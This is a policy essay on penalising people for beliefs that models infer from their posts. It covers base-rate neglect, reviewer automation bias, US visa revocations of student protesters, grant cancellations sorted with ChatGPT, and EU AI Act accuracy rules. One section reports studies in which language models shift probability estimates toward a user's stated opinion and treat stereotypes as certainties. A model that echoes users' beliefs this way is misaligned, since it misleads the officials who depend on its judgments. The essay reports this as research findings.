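If the state isn't entitled to penalise a belief, even a correct penalty is a wrong, so its benefit B is zero or negative. The condition p × B > (1 − p) × C then fails even when p, the probability that the person holds the belief, is 100%. A perfect model wouldn't justify the penalties, because the agency would have no right to punish the people it correctly identified.

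Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that the United States and most other countries have ratified, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may limit how people express their beliefs, for reasons such as public safety, but may not interfere with the beliefs themselves, even in a public emergency. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the UN General Assembly by the special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, lists as a proposed element of the right that no one may be sanctioned for mere thoughts, including desires and intentions they haven't carried out. It adds that a state may violate this protection whether or not it identified the thoughts correctly.

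Shaheed's report is an interpretation and doesn't bind governments. Shaheed acknowledges that courts have said little about the right, that its scope is poorly understood, and that the line between thought and expression isn't always clear. The United States also ratified the treaty on terms that generally stop people from enforcing it directly in American courts.

An agency could reply that it penalises what people post, and that the law allows limits on expression. But an official can judge an unlawful post, such as a threat, without inferring a belief. The agency needs belief inference when the posts are lawful and it wants to know what the writer privately thinks. The belief is then the reason for the penalty, and the posts are only evidence of it. The argument is weaker where a state uses lawful posts as one clue to a future act, and most governments would say they do this. Whether that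 description is honest depends on the second premise and on whether the agency ever looks for signs of action.

In the United States the main protection is the First Amendment. EFF cites *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Supreme Court said that noncitizens living in the country have freedom of speech, and *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which it condemned a policy that inhibited people from expressing themselves. The exceptions EFF lists are true threats, incitement to imminent violence and material support for terrorism. These are all things a person does, and a model can't establish them by estimating the person's sympathies.

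EFF is an advocate in this dispute, and its summary makes the case law look more one-sided than it is. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952) the Supreme Court let the government deport noncitizens for past membership in the Communist Party. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) it declined to question the government's stated reason for keeping out a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. Someone applying from abroad therefore has much less protection than Ines, who already lives in the country. The extent of residents' protection is still in dispute, and EFF (2026) reported in October that a federal judge had let the unions' lawsuit go forward.

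### The case for exclusion

Defenders of screening can accept most of this and still argue that a state may keep out supporters of violent groups. The DHS spokesperson who commented on Öztürk's case said, "A visa is a privilege not a right." No general rule of human rights law entitles people to enter a foreign country, and an applicant who has never arrived has no degree, job or home there to lose, so C is smaller for that person. If C were equal to B, the threshold would be 50%, which the 99%/1% model would just reach at a base rate of 1%. This is a good argument for a lower threshold at the border, but a much weaker one for cancelling the visa of someone halfway through a doctorate, and it does not justify detention at all.

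A second argument is that a missed case can kill people who had no say in the risk. Jellema discusses the psychologist John Monahan's suggestion, which reverses Blackstone, that holding ten harmless people in hospital for three days might be better than letting one person go free to kill. That ratio gives a threshold of about 9%. When Jellema applied it to an imaginary sanction of up to two years' detention for repeat violent offenders, the threshold was roughly 10%, which seemed far too low because most violence isn't murder and two years is much longer than three days. With more plausible weights, the threshold was about 50%, even though everyone subject to the sanction had several convictions for violence. Most people whom a belief model screens have no such convictions, so a missed case is far less likely to end in a death.

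Defenders can also point out that officials make mistakes without a model. In 2012, as EFF recounts, border agents turned back an Irish traveller who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", slang for partying, and joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe. A good current model would probably recognise the slang and the joke. If an agency is going to read applicants' posts anyway, whichever makes fewer mistakes, the official or the model, is the better choice.

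The threshold applies to human readers too, so an official who is right half the time shouldn't impose penalties that require 91% certainty. A model that is right more often than that official may still be well below the threshold. A model's errors can also affect more people. An official who misreads jokes harms the travellers who reach that desk, while a model with the same weakness could misread the jokes of all 55 million visa holders.

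## How operators read a flag: base-rate neglect and human review

Before an official can apply a threshold of 91%, or any other, they need to estimate how likely the flag on Ines is to be right. Her file probably doesn't include that probability. It has a "yes", a confidence of 4 out of 5 and perhaps a line from the vendor about 80% accuracy. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people make such estimates and have often found base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by the evidence about it while ignoring how rare the condition is.

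### Engineers, cabs and doctors

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

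The first group's estimates averaged 50% and the second group's 55%. The odds that a man picked at random was an engineer were 3 to 7 for the first group and 7 to 3 for the second, a 5.4-fold difference. If 50% was right for the first group, the second group's average should have been 84%.

People used the base rate when they had nothing else. For a man with no description, the two groups correctly said 30% and 70%. The description of Dick, an able and well-liked man of 30, contained no clue to his profession, yet both groups abandoned the base rate and put him at 50%. Ines's comments about concrete and her landlord could likewise make an official overlook how few students support armed groups.

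In a related experiment, the researchers told some people that predictions from such descriptions were right about 55% of the time, and told others 27%. The second group was less confident, but its predictions were no closer to the base rates. A warning that a model is often wrong may therefore make an official less sure of a flag without changing the official's conclusion.

Another well-known problem involves a witness with the same error rates as the 80%/20% belief model. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. A witness who identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time says the cab was Green. The odds that it was Green start at 15 to 85, and the testimony multiplies them by 4, which gives 60 to 85, or a 41% chance.

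In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave this problem to 52 people. Both the median and the most common answer were 80%, which 36% of them gave. Only about 10% gave an answer near the correct answer of 41%. People gave similar answers when the order of the facts, the numbers and the wording changed. Most people in the wider study were applicants to the Hebrew University who answered the problems during their entrance exams, so they had good reason to try.

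In the 1980 version of the paper, Bar-Hillel explains the error by perceived relevance. People rank information by how closely it seems to concern the case and base their judgment on the item that ranks highest. The witness's report seems more relevant than the 85% figure because it concerns this particular cab, and a flag about Ines seems more relevant than a base rate for foreign students for the same reason. Bar-Hillel also cites an experiment by Hammerton, who gave people a similar problem but left out the base rate. They showed no sign of noticing that they needed it. An official whose file contains only a flag and a score is in the same position.

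Medical training doesn't prevent base-rate neglect. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked medically trained people at Harvard how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones would test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% gave that answer and 45% said 95%, apparently by subtracting 5% from 100%. An official who learns that a model has a 20% false-positive rate could make the same mistake and conclude that 80% of its flags are right.

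### Whether psychologists have overstated the effect

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had "oversold" the fallacy. In his reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates, to an extent that depends on the task. The engineer experiment fits this view, since the five-point gap between the groups was small but statistically significant. Johnson and Tubau add that the typical error changes with how the question is asked, and that some people answer with the base rate alone.

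Koehler found that people give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience. This is encouraging for doctors, who can find out from follow-up tests how many of the patients who tested positive were ill. But an official who cancels a visa will seldom learn whether the student supported the group, so reading thousands of flags may teach the official very little about how often flags are right.

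### Counts instead of percentages

People do better when they get the same facts as natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one group. At a base rate of 1%, 10 of 1,000 students support the militants, and the 80%/20% model flags 8 of them. It also flags 198 of the other 990, so 8 of the 206 flagged students support the militants. The reader only has to add 8 and 198, because the counts already include the base rate.

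Johnson and Tubau report that 72% of the participants in one experiment answered the Harvard question correctly when researchers reworded it in this way. Across a set of similar problems, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage raised the share of right answers from 16% to about 50%. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students' share of right answers rose from 7% to 45%. Some of their tasks involved two or three test results for the same patient, which resembles the problem of an official who has a flag and a second check. The gain on those tasks was about 30 percentage points.

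The average gain from using counts is smaller. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with counts. They found that many people who failed with counts had converted them back into percentages and got lost in the harder calculation. They attribute this to German schools, which mostly teach students to calculate with probabilities.

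Professionals may also gain less than students. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, a 2015 editorial, reports that counts helped inexperienced business students more than experienced managers. It also describes brief training with tree diagrams that made intelligence analysts' estimates more coherent. Those analysts are probably the closest match to the officials who read flags. But estimates can be coherent, meaning consistent with the rules of probability, and still be wrong if the analyst starts from a bad base rate. An agency can't write "8 of 206" in a file unless it has measured its model's error rates and knows at least roughly how many supporters there are.

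### Whether models make the same mistake

An agency might hope that the model would account for the base rate. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in five experiments with more than 5,000 trials. In one experiment, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the chance that each was the doctor, was told that one of them had performed surgery, and estimated again. It also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. The researchers put these figures into Bayes' rule and compared the result with the model's second estimate.

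Both models came close to the right answer, about as close as people did in an earlier study. But in at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, while people assumed a few do. A share of zero makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so no base rate can lower the answer below 100%. If a model assumed that only supporters ever write a militant slogan, it would be certain that Ines was a supporter, however rare supporters were.

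The order of the questions also mattered. All 210 of Claude's final answers were 100% when it estimated the shares first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

The researchers then described a "Person X", who hears that a man and a woman have both performed surgery and says the man is more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's median ratings of Person X were 3 to 4 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every item and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used base rates the same way.

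The charge is weaker against the models than against people. The models had estimated that no nurse performs surgery, in which case both the man and the woman are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. The people in the study believed that some nurses do, so they had less excuse. The experiment also covered only stereotypes about sex and occupation. A model might respond quite differently to an official who uses a base rate in the student's favour, saying "very few students support this group, so the flag is probably wrong".

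Newer models are at least somewhat sensitive to base rates. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave six models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4-Flash, a version of the engineer problem. All six gave a lower probability that the person described was an engineer when there were 30 engineers than when there were 70. Three of them often just repeated the stated base rate, which is correct only when the description contains no clue to the person's profession.

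A model may do well on a famous problem because the problem was in its training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, the commercial model that had been badly overconfident on hate speech, with a question about two statements. The first was that a person has a certain occupation, and the second was that the person has that occupation and belongs to an activist group, so the second can't be more probable. Jev was right in all 500 trials with the original wording and wrong in all 500 with an edited version. Telling a model to avoid the bias may not help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such prompts on GPT-4o-mini and two open models, and the models' judgments got slightly worse on a set of problems that included base rates.

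Published tests of the strongest current models on base rates are hard to find. Those models would almost certainly solve the cab problem as written. But an official's prompt usually contains no base rate, and none of these experiments shows what a model does when it has to supply one itself.

Officials can also influence the model's answer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared models' probability estimates when a prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's own. When the user stated a belief, the estimates moved towards it by more than the evidence justified, though the effect on accuracy depended on whether a model already tended to react too much or too little. An official who asks "I think she supports them, do you agree?" is therefore likely to get a less useful second opinion than one who asks only whether she does.

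### A reviewer as a second test

Agencies often say that a person reviews every flag. A reviewer also has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, so the value of the review can be calculated in the same way as the value of the flag. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the flags on real supporters and 10% of the flags on everyone else, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. After the model's flag, the odds that Ines is a supporter are 4 to 99. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, confirmation raises the odds to 36 to 99, a probability of about 27%.

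In a population of 100,000, this reviewer would clear 17,820 of the 19,800 people whom the model wrongly flagged, and 80 of the 800 supporters it correctly flagged. Nearly three-quarters of the confirmed flags would still be wrong.

The benefit disappears quickly if the reviewer accepts some flags without checking them:

| Flags accepted without a check | Supporters confirmed | Others confirmed | Precision |
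|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720 | 1,980 | 27% |
| 1 in 10 | 728 | 3,762 | 16% |
| Half | 760 | 10,890 | 6.5% |
| All | 800 | 19,800 | 3.9% |

If a reviewer accepts one flag in ten without reading it, the number of people wrongly confirmed almost doubles. A reviewer who always defers to the flag adds no evidence, and may do harm if the next official treats the confirmation as a second piece of evidence.

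Officials would be under strong pressure to accept flags without reading the files. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 20,600 files would take about 5,150 hours, or roughly three officials working for a year. If a single scan flagged the 55 million US visa holders at the same rate, the review would take about 1,600 officials working for a year.

The 10% false-positive rate is also probably too low. Annotators in the study by Khan and colleagues accepted 85% of the sets of posts that the system cited, but also 33% of random sets. Those figures concern personal facts and are not strictly a sensitivity and a false-positive rate. But if a reviewer confirmed correct and incorrect flags at those rates, the likelihood ratio would be 2.6, and the chance that Ines is a supporter would rise only from 3.9% to about 9%.

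### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is deferring to a machine without an independent check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it produces. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Wrongly confirming the flag on Ines would be an error of commission.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong rating presented as an AI system's. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

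The stated source of advice may matter less than its content. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. An agency would therefore gain little from presenting a model's flag as an analyst's note or from reminding officials that it came from a machine.

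The effort needed to reject a flag also affects reviewers' decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they already had a favourable view of AI. If an official can confirm a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, some flags will be confirmed because rejecting them takes more work. Time pressure may have a similar effect, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier research on it is inconclusive.

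A model that keeps flagging a rare condition may change what its users expect to see. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 members of the public decided whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with a model's advice. One version of the model was trained on too many dengue cases and overdiagnosed the disease. With that version, people were worse at judging when to rely on the advice, and the model's bias and their base-rate neglect reinforced each other. With the balanced version, people got better at this over time. The study was small and its participants weren't doctors, but officials who see flags for extremism all day might similarly come to think that extremism is common.

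### When review does help

Other studies found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal work. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that didn't find the bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check.

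Officials have a stake in their work, so they may be more careful than online participants. But that stake could also push them to confirm flags, since an official is more likely to get into trouble for clearing someone who later commits an attack than for cancelling a harmless student's visa. The radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and most of them still followed wrong advice.

Making people decide before they see the machine's answer is one of the better-supported ways to reduce over-reliance, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the methods that do so. It adds that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it.

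In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, received advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Members of the general public switched to follow incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. These rates are far below the radiologists' error rates, perhaps partly because participants had already given their own answer, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The study measured only errors of commission.

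Deciding before seeing the model's output is harder to arrange for flags than for mammograms. A radiologist can read every image before seeing the model's rating, but an official who opens Ines's file already knows that she was flagged. An agency could mix in files of people the model had not flagged and ask the official to judge each one without knowing which were flagged. If officials "confirmed" support for the militants in a third of the unflagged files, the agency would know that their confirmations were weak evidence. Adding one unflagged file for every flagged one would double the work to about 10,300 hours for every 100,000 people screened.

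## What happened when flags fed real penalties

The fullest record of officials acting on flags about people's views comes from a lawsuit over US student visas. In March 2025 the State Department was launching "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other banned groups. Axios reported that AI would help review the accounts of tens of thousands of students. At a trial four months later, officials testified about how they had picked out student protesters, and most of the names had come from a website compiled by people rather than from a model.

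### Five thousand names

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association brought the case, with lawyers from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. AAUP's *Plaintiffs’ Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025) is one side's account, but it rests mostly on testimony by government witnesses.

Peter Hatch runs the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. The office normally researches criminal networks. In early March 2025 its leaders told Hatch to produce reports on student protesters. He could not remember anyone requesting such reports before. They also told the office to review more than 5,000 people listed by Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. At least 75% of the leads came from that site. Others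 came from Betar, a pro-Israel group, and from senior officials, who sometimes passed on names by word of mouth.

In this case, a flag was a profile on the website. Hatch didn't know who ran the site or how it chose people. According to the filing, people could get a profile for criticising Israel's actions in Gaza or supporting a boycott of the country. The site was therefore flagging a common opinion, while the government was looking for supporters of a banned group.

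Hatch moved analysts from units such as counterintelligence into a "Tiger Team" to review the list. He read about 200 of their reports and did not know how many there were in total.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Names on the Canary Mission list | More than 5,000 |
| Reports that Hatch read | About 200 |
| Memos recommending action that a senior State Department official had reviewed | 15 to 20 |
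| People whose files the court examined in detail | 5 |
| Arrests among those five | 4 |

The last rows understate how many people the policy affected because the judge limited the plaintiffs to five cases. AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) says the government targeted potentially hundreds of students and academics. It also cites Secretary of State Marco Rubio's suggestion that most of the first 300 or so visa cancellations were related to pro-Palestinian protests.

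The fall from 5,000 names to about 200 reports (4%) does not show how often the website was right. The analysts dropped US citizens, people who were neither students nor academics, people they could not identify and people who had not attended a protest. Hatch said this was "for the sake of expediency". None of these rules tests whether someone supports Hamas. They would drop a student who privately supported it but never marched, and keep one who marched only to call for a ceasefire.

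### What each official checked

When Canary Mission said a student had written an antisemitic article, the analysts confirmed that the student had written it but did not judge whether it was antisemitic. Hatch testified that the office only collects facts and leaves decisions to others.

The reports went next to Andre Watson, who headed the National Security Division at Homeland Security Investigations and signed letters referring people to the State Department. According to AAUP's appeal brief, these letters repeated the website's unverified allegations as fact. The Knight Institute's summary of the testimony quotes Watson agreeing that every report received under the new programme had led to a referral, so his approval added no evidence to the reports.

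Watson might have had good reason to approve them all if someone had already removed the weak cases. The Knight Institute (2025) writes in its daily trial notes that the intelligence office passed on only some of its reports. But according to Hatch, the office didn't assess whether anyone's speech was antisemitic or supported terrorism, so it had no basis for removing a case on those grounds.

At the State Department, John Armstrong, the most senior official in the consular bureau, could cancel visas directly and sent cases involving permanent residents to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He had received no formal training or guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism. When asked in court what the law on endorsing terrorism could cover, he said that calls for an arms embargo on Israel or for limits on military aid could qualify.

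With definitions that wide, nobody could have measured an error rate. A student who wanted the United States to send Israel fewer weapons could count as a correct flag under Armstrong's reading but would be a false positive under a narrower one.

Armstrong, an official, cancelled the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, the Tufts student who had co-written an article, although there was no evidence that she was antisemitic or supported terrorists. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin of the memo and approved it. Reason (2025) quotes the judge's finding that there was no evidence she had done anything except co-write the article and criticise Israel as part of a group that had joined a banned campus organisation in that criticism. She did not belong to the banned organisation.

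The officials also worked quickly. The court later unsealed the documents, and the Knight Institute lists their dates, all in March 2025:

| Person | Analysts' report | Letter to the State Department | Memo recommending action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud Khalil | 6 March | 7 March | 8 March |
| Yunseo Chung | 6 March | 7 March | 8 March |
| Badar Khan Suri | 10 March | 14 March | 15 March |
| Mohsen Mahdawi | 12 March | 14 March | 15 March |
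| Rümeysa Öztürk | 17 March | 21 March | 21 March |

Agents arrested Khalil, a Columbia graduate and permanent resident, on the day of the memo. In Öztürk's case the letter, the memo and the notice cancelling her visa all have the same date.

By the end of this process, one allegation from a website could appear in three government documents. An official who opened the file might mistake these for three separate sources, although the allegation in the second and third was copied from the first.

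### The rulings and the government's defence

Judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that the government had a policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian advocacy, and that the policy violated the First Amendment. He found that officials had targeted all five people solely for protected speech and associations. In January 2026 he declared the policy "OF NO EFFECT, VOID, ILLEGAL, SET ASIDE, AND VACATED", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

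The court was deciding whether the state may penalise the opinion at all, so its ruling does not depend on how accurate the list was.

Armstrong denied in court that there was any policy of ideological deportation. The government's lawyers began the trial by conceding that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same First Amendment rights as citizens, then said there were "nuances" involving national security, immigration and foreign policy. The Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests* reported that, outside court, Rubio has relied on a 1952 immigration law that allows deportation when a person's presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences".

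This is the government's strongest legal argument, and error rates are largely irrelevant to it. The law protects lawful beliefs and statements, but makes an exception if the Secretary of State personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. The Secretary doesn't have to show that the person supports Hamas. An official relying on this power could cancel a student's right to stay even after misreading the student's views or without assessing them at all.

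Both sides have appealed. The government wants the ruling overturned, and the plaintiffs want an injunction, which Young refused. Young also imposed a "sanction" to help the associations' members quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The appeals court has paused the sanction, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The government filed its last brief on 29 October 2026, and the court has yet to set a date for argument. AAUP says the government does not explicitly contest any of Young's findings of fact, so the appeal will probably be decided on questions of law.

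In August 2026 Judge Noël Wise also found policies of deporting foreign students for their speech unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). But on 4 December the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that reviews immigration judges' decisions, ordered Mahdawi's deportation in a case the government had earlier lost. According to the ACLU's *Mohsen Mahdawi Appeals Deportation Order Based on Lawful Speech* (2026), the board accepted that permanent residents have First Amendment rights, but held that deporting Mahdawi for lawful speech does not violate them. The ACLU, which represents Mahdawi, says the order can't take effect while the appeal is pending. The same federal appeals court will now hear both cases.

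### What is known about AI in visa screening

The officials testified about how the five cases began, and their account does not involve a language model. The claim that AI reviewed students' accounts comes from unnamed senior officials who spoke to Axios. They may well have been right, since five cases show little about thousands of other cancellations. But nobody has established in court which model the State Department used, what the model was told to look for or how many of its flags led to a penalty.

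Some of what the officials described relied on records rather than inferences about belief. They said they had checked the records of 100,000 people in the student visitor system to see whether anyone arrested or suspended from school had lost a visa, and had found no cancellations. An arrest record can be wrong or out of date, but checking it is much easier than deciding what a student privately thinks about a war.

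One official defended the AI reviews, saying it would be negligent to ignore public information about visa applicants when such tools exist. That is a fair reason to read public posts, but the officials did not give a figure for how often the flags were right.

In August 2026 a conservative news outlet reported on an internal memo extending the social media checks to foreign journalists and to a category of workers from Canada and Mexico. *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas* (Lewis, 2026) reports that the State Department would not confirm the details, though its official X account shared the outlet's article. A spokesperson said the department was vetting every foreign national seeking admission "to the maximum extent possible", using a variety of methods, to protect security and prevent fraud.

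Lewis also notes that in October 2025 the department cancelled six people's visas over comments on the killing of Charlie Kirk. Officials acting on an explicit comment have less to infer about the person's opinion, but they still have to identify who wrote it. The Wisconsin school official whom strangers blamed for a post about Kirk had not written it.

ICE's plan to watch social media in real time would extend screening to people who haven't applied for anything. Unlike visa applicants, they wouldn't know that an official may read their posts, and they wouldn't have an interview where they could answer questions.

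The three unions suing over online surveillance have not yet proved their claims. Judge Alvin Hellerstein's ruling of 1 October 2026, which EFF announced, only allows them to try. If the case reaches the stage where the government must hand over documents, it could produce the first real evidence of how the automated part works. The trial before Young did the same for the human part, since nobody outside the government had seen the reports on the students until the judge released them.

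### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Officials' use of a language model is much better documented in a case about grants. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. The American Council of Learned Societies and other scholarly groups sued, and their lawsuit produced records of how staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had sorted the projects.

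They searched for keywords and pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT. The prompt asked whether each description related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The model had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in fewer than 120 characters.

The words "at all" set an extremely low threshold. An archive of Black newspapers or a history of women's work has something to do with diversity, so a model that flags them is following the instruction correctly. The prompt also left DEI undefined, so nobody could determine which flags were false positives. A stronger model would not have fixed these problems, because they came from the prompt.

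A short description is also weak evidence about a project that may have taken years to plan. An official could have read the full application, which the agency already had. That would have taken longer, but the agency was cancelling existing grants and had no emergency that required limiting the answer to 120 characters.

In May 2026 a federal judge ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. The flags concerned projects, not the beliefs of the people running them, so the case provides little evidence about how well a model can judge a person. But officials did base penalties on one-line answers from a general chatbot, and an agency could ask the same kind of question about Ines by changing a few words.

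### Matching voters to immigration records

Data matching compares two sets of official records and flags the people who appear in both. It doesn't involve guessing anyone's opinions, and officials can check the result afterwards, so its errors tend to be discovered.

In January 2019 Texas announced that it had matched about 95,000 registered voters to driving licence records that listed them as noncitizens, and that about 58,000 of them had voted. Many had become citizens after getting their licences. Within days the state told counties that about 25,000 of the names should not have been on the list, so at least a quarter of the flags were wrong. Texas withdrew the list that April to settle lawsuits. A 2026 claim that about 16,000 people had voted unlawfully in Nevada was reportedly reduced to under 200. If both figures are right, at most about 1 in 80 of the original cases remained.

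The base rate explains much of this. Very few noncitizens register to vote, so even a small share of outdated records among millions of citizens produces more wrong matches than right ones. The flagged voters could show a naturalisation certificate, but Ines has no document that proves she doesn't support a militant group.

The Justice Department has also tried matching on a national scale, collecting states' unredacted voter data to compare with immigration databases. A federal judge in Washington struck down the policy in October 2026. According to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*, the judge reasoned that the voting laws the department relied on were meant to protect the right to vote, not take it away.

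### Xinjiang's policing platform

The largest known programme of this kind is in China. Police in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones, cameras and officers' reports and flags people for investigation. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the app that officers use with it. Officers had to look into behaviour such as avoiding neighbours, seldom using the front door and using an unusual amount of electricity. These were supposed to be signs of extremism, though each has many ordinary explanations.

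In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police bulletins as the *China Cables*. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", their term for internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese government called the documents a fabrication and says the centres were for vocational training and preventing terrorism.

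The 64% measures what officials did, not how often the platform was right. An agency could easily report a figure like this as a confirmation rate, and it would look like high precision.

If the platform flagged new people at that week's pace for a year, it would flag about 1.3 million, or roughly 13% of the 10 million or so people in southern Xinjiang. Even if 1% of the population were violent extremists, a generous assumption, and the platform found all of them, at most about 8% of its flags would be correct. That week may not be typical, because it fell during a mass arrest campaign. But the flags would have to be far rarer, or extremists far more common, before most of the people confined could have been extremists.

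Another bulletin covered people who had used a particular file-sharing app. It told officials to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for "concentrated training". This made detention the default for anyone flagged, so a lack of information about someone made their detention more likely.

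## What accuracy and confidence reports to require before use

As far as the public record shows, none of the agencies in these cases published an error rate before penalising people, and few rules would have required them to. But laws on AI, privacy, evidence and credit reports do contain accuracy requirements, and a stricter rule for belief inference could borrow from several of them.

### Europe's "appropriate" accuracy

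The EU's AI Act classes systems that public authorities use to examine visa applications, or to assess the security risk a traveller poses, as "high-risk". Article 15, which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 15* page, requires developers of these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum and doesn't specify a metric. A developer could declare a macro F1 of 0.80 from a test with equal numbers of supporters and non-supporters, and an immigration office still couldn't tell from that figure how many innocent people the system would flag.

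The duty isn't in force yet. It was due to apply to developers from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July and postponed the date for areas such as employment and law enforcement. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* page.

High-risk systems must also allow for human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, developers must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how often those people reject a wrong output.

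One provision of the Act is stronger than its American counterpart. Any system in a listed area counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their interests or behaviour. Developers of other systems in those areas can usually argue that theirs aren't high-risk because they have no material influence on decisions. Inferring Ines's sympathies is profiling, so an immigration office in the EU couldn't avoid the duties by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

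The Act also bans some uses outright, but the bans miss cases like Ines's. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The 2026 amendments, described on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, added bans on sexual deepfakes but did not change this one. An official who cancels a visa over a person's sympathies isn't predicting a crime, and one who also considers an arrest record is no longer relying solely on profiling. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the provision does not ban all crime forecasting. Freshfields explains that a separate ban on inferring political opinions applies only when a system works from biometric data, such as facial features or keystroke patterns. That ban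 would cover a system that sorted students by politics using their faces, but not one that used their comments.

The GDPR, Europe's general privacy law, already applies. Article 9 forbids processing data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs unless an exception applies, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data. One exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public". Ines made her comments public, but it is hard to argue that the exception covers a sympathy that was wrongly inferred from them.

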